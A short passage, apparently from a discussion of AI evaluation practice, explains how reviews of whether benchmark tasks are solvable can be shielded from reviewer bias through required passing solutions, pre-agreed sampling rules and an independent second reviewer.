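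A task review is easier to protect from bias than a general opinion about risk. A reviewer who wants to please a developer would be tempted to call doubtful tasks solvable, since that lets the low score stand. Requiring a solution that passes the grader makes this much harder. The reviewer could still leave doubtful tasks out of the sample or overlook a shortcut in a solution. The parties can prevent selective sampling by agreeing on the sampling rule before anyone sees the results. A second reviewer whom the developer did not choose could rerun and read a few of the solutions to catch shortcuts.
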